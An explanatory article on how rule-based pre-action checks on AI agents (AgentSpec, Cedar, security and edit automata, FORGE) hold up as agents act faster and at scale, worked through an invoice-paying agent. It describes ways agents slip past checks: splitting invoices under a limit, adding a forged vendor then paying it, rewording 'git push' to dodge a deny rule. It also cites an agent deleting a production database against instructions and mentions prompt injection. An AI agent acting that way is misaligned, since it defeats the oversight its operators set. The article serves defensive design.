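# Whether fixed rule-based checks stay sound as AI agents act faster and at larger scale

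## What a rule-based check on an agent's action does

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, editing database records or making payments. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses each action by generating text. The model can choose wrongly, and an outsider can sometimes steer its choice by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Developers therefore add a test that runs before the action. Often this is a fixed rule-based check, which is written by hand, run by ordinary code, and gives the same answer for the same inputs until a person edits it.

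*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the defences that ship with such agents as mostly rule-based. The rules are typically short, and the paper's examples are a refusal to send money above a set amount, a list of the tools an agent may call, and a prompt to the user before any deletion. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made a service of this kind generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

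Stock exchanges and banks applied similar rules to orders and payments long before AI agents existed. But agents are taking more actions, acting faster, stringing actions into longer chains and getting better at finding other ways to reach a goal. How these changes affect the value of a fixed rule depends on whether the code enforces the written policy and whether the policy covers the harm, two questions that are easily confused.

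### From proposed call to verdict

A language model acts by writing the name of a tool and its arguments (for a payment, the payee and amount), and a separate program, the orchestrator, makes the call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* puts the check at this point because the model has no other way to affect the outside world. The check compares the proposed call's arguments and some recorded state with the rules, then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it until a person decides. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, give the example of a spending limit that blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user to confirm one between $100 and $500, so smaller purchases go through unattended.

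A hard block is a refusal that neither the agent nor the person at the keyboard can override, and a soft block is a warning that the person can dismiss.

Products differ in how they settle conflicts between rules. Claude Code, a coding agent, checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's documentation. Docker's agent software uses the order deny, allow, ask. A command that matches both an "ask" rule and an "allow" rule therefore waits for a person's approval in Claude Code but runs without approval in Docker's software.

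The inputs to a check come from sources that deserve different degrees of trust. In one rule that AWS publishes, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. The number of items comes from the model's own tool call, so the check can limit that number but cannot verify it. Everything else has to come from the program that hosts the agent. In Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for such checks, the host passes in a snapshot of the session with each call, and the check can take earlier tool calls or approvals into account only if the snapshot contains them.

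A check with sound logic can still fail if it relies on a badly chosen snapshot. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on a benchmark and found that agents without safeguards made forbidden database changes in 11.1% of episodes. Safeguards that examined the evidence before each change did not significantly reduce that rate. Im traced some of the failures to the summary the safeguards read, which left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the safeguards turned down valid requests. These were false alarms, meaning harmless actions that a check blocks or sends to a person. A miss is a harmful action that the check, or the person approving, lets through. The missing facts explain Im's false alarms better than they explain the misses.

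### The parts of a rule

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing these rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, such as a money transfer the agent is about to make. A predicate is a yes-or-no test in ordinary code. The enforcement is what happens if every predicate is true.

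In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but other people may have the same name. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, it pauses the agent and asks the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider leaves the decision to the model, so the same fixed rule can lead to different outcomes.

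A rule's accuracy depends largely on its predicates. For example, one rule stops a robot arm from pouring liquid onto anything that should stay dry, and its predicate is a list of objects that are allowed to get wet. The list includes a houseplant but not a laptop. If the list is wrong about an object, the rule will be wrong about it too.

### How AgentSpec performed

Wang and colleagues tested the language in three domains, first with human-written rules and then with rules from OpenAI's o1, the strongest model available to them.

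| Domain | Test cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 750 risky instructions | Flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Robot arm | 250 hazardous tasks | Agent completed no hazardous task | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Driving | 8 law-breaking scenarios | All runs kept the law | Prevented 5 of 8 violations |

For each of 25 kinds of risk, the researchers wrote rules from a description of the risk, then gave a coding agent 30 instructions of that kind. The agent refused many of them. Of the 422 times it went ahead, the rules flagged 333, or 79%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs as a user would and passed 58 as harmless. Leaving out two categories in which the agent ran code that did not contain the fault in question gives 333 of 364, or 91%, which matches the paper's headline figure of "over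 90%". Of the 31 cases still unflagged, 22 belong to one category, side-channel vulnerabilities.

Without the rules, the robot arm completed up to 79% of the tasks in a hazard category. With them it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The driving rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios. For o1's robot rules, the paper also describes the 95.56% figure as the share of risky cases stopped, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 71%. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while average agent runs took about 10 and 25 seconds, so speed was not an obstacle in any of the tests.

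Some of o1's rules ran correctly but did not cover every dangerous case. When asked to protect critical configuration files, o1 tended to cover only the files named in its examples. Its rule for fog and rain kept the car below 30 km/h only in the fast lane.

These are favourable conditions for a rule. The people who wrote the rules started from descriptions of the risks in the test, the instructions were openly dangerous, and each case stood alone, so nothing could accumulate from one to the next. The tests also did not examine whether an agent would look for a way round a block. Rules also transfer poorly between settings. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on a rival method that used AgentSpec as its baseline, reports that rules for one suite of tasks caught nearly every violating action there but almost none in another suite,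 which had different tools and different authorised recipients.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran a harder comparison in *Soteria*. They gave four models 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and file handling, and measured the share of tasks in which the agent never broke the domain's policy, whether or not it completed the task. Depending on model and domain, the share ran from 41.9% to 90.4% with the policy only in the prompt, and from 46.5% to 93.0% with AgentSpec added. It was higher with AgentSpec in eight of the twelve pairings of model and domain, the same in two and lower in two. Code applies its rules consistently, so the remaining violations presumably occurred where the AgentSpec rules failed to express the policy, for example where it required steps in a certain order. He and colleagues' own system scored 100% throughout, but it blocked actions with the same formulas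 that scored the results. While auditing the results, they had to correct some formulas that misstated the policy and add others that were missing.

### Why developers keep the rules outside the model

Writing the policy into the model's instructions would be far easier than enforcing it with a rule-based check. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and notes that it offers no guarantee. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly instructed to change nothing. She attributes the loss to a policy that existed only as a request, whereas ordinary access control would have refused the command.

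A model can break its instructions even when no outsider has persuaded it to. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested small models that had a policy to follow, then added to their context one earlier case with a correct outcome. For one model, which came out in August 2026, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%. Most of the models that the researchers questioned judged the forbidden release to be allowed, so they were misreading the policy, not knowingly violating it. A mitigation raised the share to 100%, but it could be applied only after someone had discovered the problem.

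A rule-based check is code that runs outside the model. Cedar, the language in which AWS customers write their rules, returns the same decision for identical requests, whatever order the rules come in. People can read the rules, and software can check them for mistakes before they go live, such as a refund rule that no request could satisfy because it requires the customer to be both gold and platinum. Díaz and colleagues value the same properties, but they point out that a rule can allow a harmful action in a context its writers did not anticipate. For example, an agent that sends an email after reading a document may be sending a summary the user wanted or leaking the document's contents. For that reason, Google pairs its rules with learned checks, which are trained models that judge whether an action should go ahead.

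### Soundness and adequacy

A check is sound if it never lets through an action that breaks the written policy. A programmer can in principle test or prove this by checking the code against the policy. A written policy is adequate if it covers the harm it was meant to prevent, and it can stop being adequate when the world changes, even if the code stays the same.

Unsound checks are easy to write. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a support agent that handles a $149 order and must never refund more than the order total. Saboo and Dong rightly enforce this limit in code instead of leaving it to the prompt, but their sample code blocks an update to the orders table only if its text lacks the characters "149.00". A refund of $9,149.00 would pass because it contains those characters.

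Soundness does not rule out false alarms. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a limit of "$500 or less" and then gives code that tests for amounts under 500. The code blocks a refund of exactly $500, which the policy permits, and it is still sound. (So is a check that blocks everything.)

A check in Claude Code can be sound even when the policy it enforces is inadequate. Suppose a company wants to keep unreviewed work out of its shared code, so it adopts the policy that the agent may not run commands beginning with "git push", the usual way to upload changes. Claude Code enforces this policy as written, so the check is sound. The policy is inadequate because an agent can make the same upload with the command "git -C . push", which doesn't match the rule. Whether that command then runs depends on the other settings. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that such a rule "isn't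 a security boundary around the program". If the company's written policy had been "no uploads", the same check would be unsound, so the policy's wording has to be settled before anyone can judge whether the check is sound.

### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a company might have an accounts-payable agent that reads invoices and pays them. The company's policy lets the agent pay without approval only if two preconditions are met: the amount is under $10,000 and the payee is on the approved vendor list. Someone in finance must approve every other payment. The agent can therefore pay a listed vendor $9,999 at once but needs approval to pay $10,000.

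In AgentSpec, this check takes two rules. One sends payments of $10,000 or more to a person for review, and the other does the same for payments to anyone not on the list. Combining both conditions in a single rule would make the check unsound, because the rule would fire only when both were true. A $50,000 payment to a listed vendor would then go out without review.

Even if the code is correct, the policy only approximates the company's aim, which is to avoid paying money it does not owe. Neither precondition checks whether the money is owed, so a false invoice for $9,000 in the name of a listed vendor meets both. The policy also sets no limit on the total of many payments. The company may have sensibly accepted these gaps because it expected losses under $10,000 to be rare enough to cost less than the staff time needed to check every invoice. That judgement would have been based on the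 number and kind of payments the company had in mind when it chose the figure.

Suppose the company changes one thing at a time: how many payments the agent makes, how quickly it makes them, how many steps lead up to each, or how capable the agent is of finding routes to its goal. Soundness has weakened if payments of $10,000 or more, or payments to unlisted payees, start going out without approval. Adequacy has weakened if every payment that skips approval meets both preconditions but the company still loses more to payments it did not owe. The question is which of the four changes weakens soundness and which weakens adequacy.

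## How volume and speed change what a check lets through

Suppose the company keeps the same rules but gives the invoice agent more payments to make. Let N be the number of payments a day, q the share of payments that are harmful, and m the share of harmful payments that the check lets through. The check then misses an expected N × q × m harmful payments a day. If payments are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a day is 1 − (1 − qm)^N, because the probability that a given payment is not a miss is 1 − qm, and a day without misses requires this of all N payments.

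Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 and m is 5%, so each payment has a 1 in 200,000 chance of being a miss. Both figures are invented, and 5% is an optimistic miss rate, since the hand-written AgentSpec rules failed to flag 9% or 21% of attempts to run risky code, depending on which categories count. Suppose also that the check stops 1% of harmless payments.

| Per day | 200 payments | 200,000 payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
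| Harmful payments | 0.02 | 20 |
| Misses | 0.001 (one in 1,000 days) | 1 |
| Chance of at least one miss | 0.1% | 63% |
| Harmful payments stopped | 0.019 | 19 |
| False alarms | 2 | 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.94% | 0.94% |

The share of true alarms is the same at both volumes because harmful and harmless payments grow together, but the workload is a thousand times larger. One employee can look into two stopped payments a day, but 2,000 would take a department or much less care over each. To get back to one miss in 1,000 days at the higher volume, the company would have to cut m from 5% to 0.005%. Stricter rules usually stop more harmless payments, and each additional 1% of harmless payments stopped adds 2,000 alarms a day.

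Higher volume does not clearly make the policy worse. The $10,000 limit balances expected losses against the cost of checking, and both grow in proportion to the number of payments, so the limit is as sensible at 200,000 payments a day as at 200. This reasoning works for losses the company can treat as a running cost, such as an occasional $9,000 overpayment, but not for a harm it could not survive even once, such as losing the only copy of its customer records. If an agent's misses cause that kind of harm, the chance of at least one miss is about 31% over a year at 200 actions a day, and at 200,000 a day a miss is close to certain within a week.

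### How fast agent activity is growing

The published figures measure computing capacity, users, spending or tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write). They do not count actions, so they show only roughly how fast N is rising.

In November 2026, Li estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much agent work the world's AI chips could support, combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs models (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). By this estimate, capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6 times. At 4.6 times a year, capacity would grow a thousandfold in about four and a half years. Capacity only limits how much agents can do, though, and much of it may go unused. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports another Epoch AI estimate, that chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents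 at once on leading models, but leaves open whether anyone will want that many.

Use has grown faster than capacity in some places. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on coding agents among OpenAI's researchers doubled roughly every month. If that pace lasted, spending would grow about a thousandfold in ten months, but these researchers are probably among the heaviest users anywhere.

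Token counts have also risen quickly, but they are harder to interpret. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), accounts the service classes as agents produced 76% of its tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, and the service's total token volume was nearly 25 times January's. Rijo (2026), in *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops*, reports 14-fold growth in agent use between February and August. But more than 85% of what agents spent on tokens went on cached prompts, which are text the model had already processed. An agent typically rereads its earlier steps each time it takes a new one, so a long task can use many more tokens per action than a short one.

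### Why a fixed rule's misses come in clusters

A fixed rule misses the same kinds of harmful payment every time, whereas the misses in the arithmetic so far were random. A forged $9,000 invoice in the name of a listed vendor always passes, and a forged $50,000 invoice always goes to a person. For such a rule, m = 5% means that 5% of harmful payments are of kinds the rule does not cover.

The formulas would still hold if payments arrived independently and in a steady mix, but harmful payments often share a cause. Suppose a fault in a supplier's billing system makes it send each invoice twice, with a new number on the second copy. Every copy is for less than $10,000 and comes from a listed vendor, so the agent pays them all. An average of one miss a day could then mean 1,000 misses on one day and none on the other 999. The chance of a miss on any given day would be 0.1% instead of 63%, but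 at $9,000 each, the misses on the bad day would cost $9 million. A company that assumed independence would expect misses on too many days and prepare for far too small a loss on the worst one.

Once somebody notices the duplicate invoices, the company can fix this kind of failure by adding a rule, but no rule can stop a clerk's attention from lapsing. Repeating a familiar case is also safe. If the rule handles the monthly rent correctly for one office, paying rent on a thousand adds no new way for it to fail. Volume therefore matters because it brings more varied situations, and because more payments can go through a gap before anyone notices it.

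The number of gaps in a rule is therefore a poor guide to the danger. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes this point about software, where ten faults that users can reach only through an obscure menu threaten fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. Likewise, a gap that affects a common type of invoice is worse than several that affect rare types. If a thousand companies copy the same published rule, they all have the same gaps, so a fraudster who gets a false invoice past one company can try it on the other 999.

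### Estimating how often a new kind of case appears

The company can estimate how often new kinds of payment will turn up, even though it can't list them in advance. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next payment is of a new kind is s/n, where n is the number of payments so far and s is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces the method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German ciphers in the Second World War.

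The estimate works because s/n is, on average, close to the chance that the next case is of a new kind. A kind that makes up a share p of all cases appears exactly once in n cases with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all kinds gives the expected value of s/n, the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). The same kind is absent from the first n cases and then appears in the next one with probability p(1 − p)^n. Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that the next case is of a new kind. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term. That factor is slightly below 1 for rare kinds, so the estimate is slightly too high on average.

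Suppose the company sorts its last 10,000 payments into kinds and finds 40 kinds that occurred only once. The estimated share of new payments whose kind is absent from the log is then 40/10,000, or 0.4%. At 200 payments a day, about four such payments would arrive every five days. At 200,000 a day, about 800 would arrive on the first day, some of them repeats of the same new kind.

The rate falls as the log grows if the number of kinds is limited. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. The chance that the next report would reveal a new defect was about 28% after 25 reports and under 1% after 100. The estimate s/n, which they describe as a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. With 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure in just 53% of simulated samples, so a company that needs a real ceiling should add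 a margin.

The estimate also holds only for cases from the same source. *STADS* (2018) applies it to automated software testing, where a program generates the inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object that such a figure reflects how the program generates inputs, not how people use the software. A developer who tests a payment rule on generated invoices has the same problem. Even a log of real payments becomes a poor guide once the company gives the agent a new tool, or once a fraudster starts choosing invoices to get past the rule.

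The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the company sorted payments only by what its check reads (under $10,000 or not, listed payee or not), there would be four kinds. All four would soon have appeared more than once, and the estimate would be zero while forged invoices continued to pass. The kinds have to reflect whether the company owes the money, which is harder to record. Even then, most new kinds will be harmless, so s/n measures how often a case comes up that the rule's writers may not have considered, and the miss rate should be much lower than s/n.

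### When the facts change between check and payment

Every miss so far has met both of the company's preconditions, so the problem is adequacy. Speed can also make a check unsound.

Suppose the company adds a cumulative limit, a rule on the total of many actions instead of on each one. Its agents together may spend only what remains of a monthly budget, which is $50,000. Ten agents are working at once, each with a $9,000 invoice, and all ten read the budget before any of them pays. Every invoice passes the check because $9,000 is less than $50,000, so the agents pay $90,000 in total, $40,000 over the limit. If they had gone one at a time, the check would have allowed five payments and stopped the sixth, because only $5,000 would have been left. A developer who tested the check with a single agent would have missed the problem.

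Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, a kind of race condition. A rule that depends only on the proposed call, such as a limit on the amount, avoids this fault as long as the call that runs is the one that was checked. A rule that relies on a budget, a vendor list or a snapshot from the host program can fail if those facts change before the action. Waiting for approval lengthens the gap. For example, a manager may approve a payment in the morning to a vendor that a colleague removes from the list at noon.

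Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such faults in agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They used 66 tasks from an existing benchmark covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack, each needing at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. A change between the two calls could do damage, but the researchers did not measure how often this would happen. Their automatic detector, which worked from descriptions of the tools, found only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's solutions and 14% in the agent's plans.

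A more promising defence merged the two calls into a single tool, which removed the model's reasoning step between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Lilienthal and Hong call the merged tool atomic, meaning indivisible, but another agent can still act in 0.07 seconds.

How much that matters depends on volume. If 200,000 payments a day draw on one budget at an even pace, there are about 2.3 every second. During a gap of 1.70 seconds, about four other payments go out on average. With a gap of 0.07 seconds, at least one other payment goes out during the gap roughly 15% of the time. If the gap stays the same length, the number of overlaps rises with the square of volume, because there are more payments and each one overlaps with more of the others. With a gap of 1.70 seconds, there is less than one overlap a day at 200 payments a day and nearly 800,000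 at 200,000. An overlap breaks the limit only when the remaining budget can't cover both payments, so a small company might run a faulty check for years without noticing.

Combining the check and the deduction into one indivisible step fully fixes the problem. In a single instruction, the program tells the database to subtract $9,000 from the remaining budget if at least that much is left, and to refuse otherwise. The database carries out such instructions on the same record one at a time, so the first five agents each reserve $9,000 and the other five are refused. No agent pays until it has a reservation. This works regardless of how many agents there are or how closely together they act.

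The reservation has to last until the outcome of the payment is certain. If the bank rejects the payment, the program returns the money to the budget. If the program crashes halfway, the $9,000 stays reserved until somebody finds out whether the payment went through. This may block a legitimate payment, but it cannot cause overspending. Releasing the money automatically after ten minutes could cause overspending, because a slow bank might still complete the payment after that.

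Database engineers have used this repair for decades, but researchers have barely begun to study the problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists only two papers on these races. One is Lilienthal and Hong's. The other found the fault common in ten open-source browser agents, where a page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

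### Losses before anyone can stop the agent

Even a check with no race condition can let a new kind of harm through, and someone then has to stop the agent. The total loss is roughly the action rate × the loss per action × the time to stop. The time to stop runs from the first harmful action until the last one takes effect. It includes the time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the agent, plus the time until any payments already on their way go through.

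Suppose a faulty software update makes the agent send every payment, each for $9,000, to a listed vendor that is not owed the money, and the company needs 30 minutes to stop it. At 200 payments a day, about four go out in that time and the loss is around $37,500. At 200,000 a day, more than 4,000 go out and the loss is around $37.5 million. To keep the loss at $37,500, the company would have to stop the agent in 1.8 seconds, which is too fast for any procedure that includes a person. The trading firm Knight Capital had this problem in 2012, when faulty software sent orders faster than its staff could work out what was wrong.

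The formula gives a rough figure. The loss per action is smaller if the bank can recall some of the payments, and the average loss falls proportionally if the fault affects only one payment in ten. Even with these adjustments, the main difficulty remains that speeding up an agent does not speed up its supervisors.

A cumulative limit caps the loss no matter how long it takes to stop the agent. With $50,000 left in the budget and a working reservation step, the faulty agent can lose no more than $50,000. But the limit has to leave room for ordinary business. A company that properly pays 200,000 invoices a day averaging $1,000 needs a daily limit of at least $200 million, which would not have prevented the $37.5 million loss. Separate limits for each vendor would catch some faults much sooner, particularly those that repeatedly pay the same vendor.

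### Rules that hold at any volume

Some rules remain just as effective as volume grows. They express an invariant, a condition that must be true after every action, such as an account balance never falling below zero. If breaking the condition is itself the harm, and the system that holds the resource refuses every action that would break it, then m is zero for that harm, and N × q × m is zero at any N.

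Where a check is enforced matters as much as how it is worded. A check in the program that makes the agent's tool calls covers only the calls that pass through that program. Another program with the same bank login can bypass the check and spend the budget. If the company instead puts $50,000 into a separate account with no overdraft and gives the agents access only to that account, the bank enforces the limit on every payment, whichever program sends it. Similarly, a coding agent whose database login has no right to delete records can't delete any, however many times it tries.

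In practice, bugs in the code can keep m above zero, and rare bugs show up more often at higher volume. A bug that lets through one bad transaction in ten million would do so about once every 137 years at 200 transactions a day, and about once every 50 days at 200,000.

Most of what the company wants is hard to express as an invariant. A limit of $10,000 per payment is easy to enforce, but it is not an invariant on spending, since a $12,000 bill can be split into two payments of $6,000. "Spend no more than $50,000" is an invariant because the bank can enforce it by checking only the account balance. The bank has no such check for "pay only what we owe", since no system holds a complete and reliable record of what the company owes.

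## Chains of actions that each pass the check

A rule that checks each payment separately cannot detect harm that builds up over several payments. Suppose a listed vendor sends the company an invoice for $45,000. A single payment would need approval, but the agent makes five payments of $9,000. Each is under $10,000 and goes to a listed vendor, so all five go out without approval. The agent might do this without trying to avoid the check, for example because the vendor's payment page refuses larger amounts. Some bank customers deliberately split cash deposits in the same way to stay under a reporting threshold.

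The rule returns the same result for the same inputs, so if it allows one payment of $9,000 to this vendor, it allows the next one too. With k payments, the agent can send just under k × $10,000 without approval. If the limit were lowered to $1,000, the agent would need 46 payments instead of five to send the same total, which is no obstacle to a fast agent.

The vendor list has a different gap. Suppose the company also lets the agent add suppliers to the list, because that step moves no money. A forged $9,000 invoice arrives from a firm that isn't on the list. The agent adds the firm, which the rules permit, and then pays it, which the rules also permit now that the firm is listed. The check tests whether the payee is on the list but not who put it there, so the agent can satisfy the check by adding the payee itself.

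The check is sound in both cases because every payment meets both preconditions, but the policy is inadequate. If the company's policy had been "no invoice of $10,000 or more goes out without approval", the same code would be unsound, because checking payments one at a time cannot enforce a rule about whole invoices.

Longer chains also make gaps harder to find by testing. An agent with 20 tools can call them in 3.2 million different five-step sequences, and a developer who tests each tool separately tests none of those sequences.

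### What a monitor can enforce

The obvious repair is a check that remembers earlier actions. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a check can achieve. His monitor watches a program's steps one at a time and halts the program just before a step that would break the policy. It knows what has happened so far in this run, but not what will happen next or what could have happened in another run. A policy therefore has to meet three requirements before a monitor can enforce it:

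1. The policy must judge each run separately. In symbols, a set of runs Π satisfies the policy exactly when some test p(σ) is true of every run σ in Π.
2. If a finite run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad run continue in the hope that later steps will put it right.
3. A run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have grounds to act.

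Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

"Never pay out more than $50,000 in total" is a safety property, because one particular payment takes the total over the limit and no later payment can undo that. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the company might still pay an invoice tomorrow, however long it has waited. In Schneider's similar example from commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, since the seller can just stop.

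### The automaton for a running total

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton has states, which record the information about earlier steps that the rule depends on, and transitions between them. Before each step, the monitor looks for a transition that starts from the current state and matches the step. If it finds one, it allows the step and updates the state. Otherwise, it halts the program.

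Suppose the company requires approval once the total paid on an invoice would reach $10,000, and suppose for simplicity that payments come only in amounts of $3,000, $6,000 and $9,000. The automaton for unapproved payments has four states, one for each total it can reach:

| State: paid so far | Pay $3,000 | Pay $6,000 | Pay $9,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 (start) | go to $3,000 | go to $6,000 | go to $9,000 |
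| $3,000 | go to $6,000 | go to $9,000 | no transition |
| $6,000 | go to $9,000 | no transition | no transition |
| $9,000 | no transition | no transition | no transition |

The first $9,000 instalment takes the automaton to the bottom row, where it has no transitions left, so the monitor stops the second. For real amounts, a programmer would replace the table with a running total, s. The monitor would allow a payment of x only if s + x is under $10,000, and after allowing it would add x to s.

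The company's original limit on each payment is a one-state automaton. All three payments lead back to that state, so the automaton is in the same state after five payments as before the first. A one-state automaton accepts any run whose steps would each pass alone, whatever their order or number.

The vendor rule already relies on a record of past actions, the vendor list, but the agent can edit it. Schneider's automaton for access control keeps a similar record of who may do what, and it allows a user to grant a right only if that user has the right to grant it. The company could take away the agent's right to add vendors, or it could record which vendors the agent added and require a person to approve the first payment to each.

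### Why information flow falls outside

Suppose a company is close to bankruptcy, and for that reason its agent pays a supplier on Friday instead of Monday. A supplier who knows the agent's habits can infer the company's trouble from the date. But the run contains no sign of a leak, because a healthy company might also pay on a Friday. The date reveals something only if the agent would have paid on a different day had the company been healthy, and the monitor never observes that run. The policy "reveal nothing about our finances" therefore fails the first requirement.

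Halting runs can even create a leak. If healthy and failing companies both pay on either day, an observer can't tell them apart by payment date. If a monitor then stops every failing company from paying on Monday, an observer who sees a Monday payment can tell that the company is healthy. Safety properties don't have this problem, because removing runs from a set that satisfies a safety property can't make the set violate it.

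Monitors that guard secrets therefore block more than leaks. Schneider's example is a two-state automaton that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, which also stops harmless messages. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reduces such false alarms by attaching labels to files. In its example, a coding agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then tries to upload the report again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the commands are identical, because copying the inventory also transferred its "sensitive" label to the report. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether assumes that the contents moved, even if they did not.

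On two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a learned check, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. But the researchers counted only attacks whose every step Tether could trace and interpret, and they refined its policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by reading their content. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about where data flows.

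### Holding actions back

A halting monitor can detect a split invoice only after the company has paid the first $9,000. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors, which they call edit automata, that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can simulate a series of actions while holding them back, then release them once the whole series proves valid. The company's monitor could hold the day's payments until evening, add them up by invoice, and send any invoice that reached $10,000 to a person.

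Edit automata can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose every batch of payments must end with an entry in the audit log. An unfinished batch breaks the rule, but adding the entry repairs it, so the rule fails Schneider's second requirement. An edit automaton can still enforce the rule by holding each batch until the entry arrives. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works if doing nothing is valid, a program can decide whether any finite run is valid, and an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments are valid.

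The last condition excludes some ordinary rules. Suppose an agent must eventually close every supplier dispute it opens, and it always opens the next one before closing the previous one. It obeys the rule because it closes every dispute, but at least one is always open. The monitor can release the agent's actions only when no dispute is open, so it would wait forever.

Holding also fails when the agent needs a real result before it can continue. For example, Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the agent's next step depends on the reply. A monitor also can't hold a payment until evening if the payment is due at noon.

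### Events that a monitor can only observe

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock or an administrator's change to someone's permissions. A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent every step that would break the property.

Basin and colleagues give two examples of rules with time limits. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the login. The second requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within three time units. Both are safety properties, but the second is unenforceable because the passing of time breaks it, and a monitor can't prevent time from passing. They also prove that a program can decide whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton can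 express the rule, but that no program can do this for every rule in the broader class of context-free languages.

At the company, staff and other software may change a vendor's bank details without going through the agent's monitor. The monitor can still enforce a three-day wait between such a change and the next payment because it controls the payment, but it can't enforce a promise to pay within 30 days.

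### Tracing causes across agents

Suppose the company has one agent read invoices, another maintain the vendor list, and a third make payments. The third agent receives only a request to pay a listed vendor, with no sign that the second agent added the vendor a minute earlier because of a forged invoice.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which addresses this problem. FORGE is the current version of a system first called PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems). It records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. For example, a tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's message depends on every message in the model's context. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE follows the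 arrows backwards to find everything that could have led to it.

The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. The company could write:

```
FromNewVendor(e, v) :- AddVendor(e, v).
FromNewVendor(e, v) :- DependsOn(e, d), FromNewVendor(d, v).
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, v), FromNewVendor(a, v), not Approved(a, v).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks the event that added vendor v. The second passes the mark to every event that depends on a marked one, and it can apply to its own results, so it works for a chain of any length. The third blocks a marked payment to v unless a person has approved it.

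FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and every relevant influence appears in the graph. If one agent writes to the vendor database, another reads from it, and FORGE does not record the connection, the graph has no path between them and the payment goes out.

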